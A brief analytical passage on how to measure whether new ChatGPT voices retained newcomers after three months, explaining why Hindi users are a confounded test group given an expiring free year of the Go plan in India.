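A useful check would be whether the extra newcomers spoke to ChatGPT and were still using it three months later. Hindi would be a poor choice for this test, because the free year of Go that began in India in November 2025 started to run out only weeks after the new voices arrived. Any drop in use then could hide a gain from the voices.
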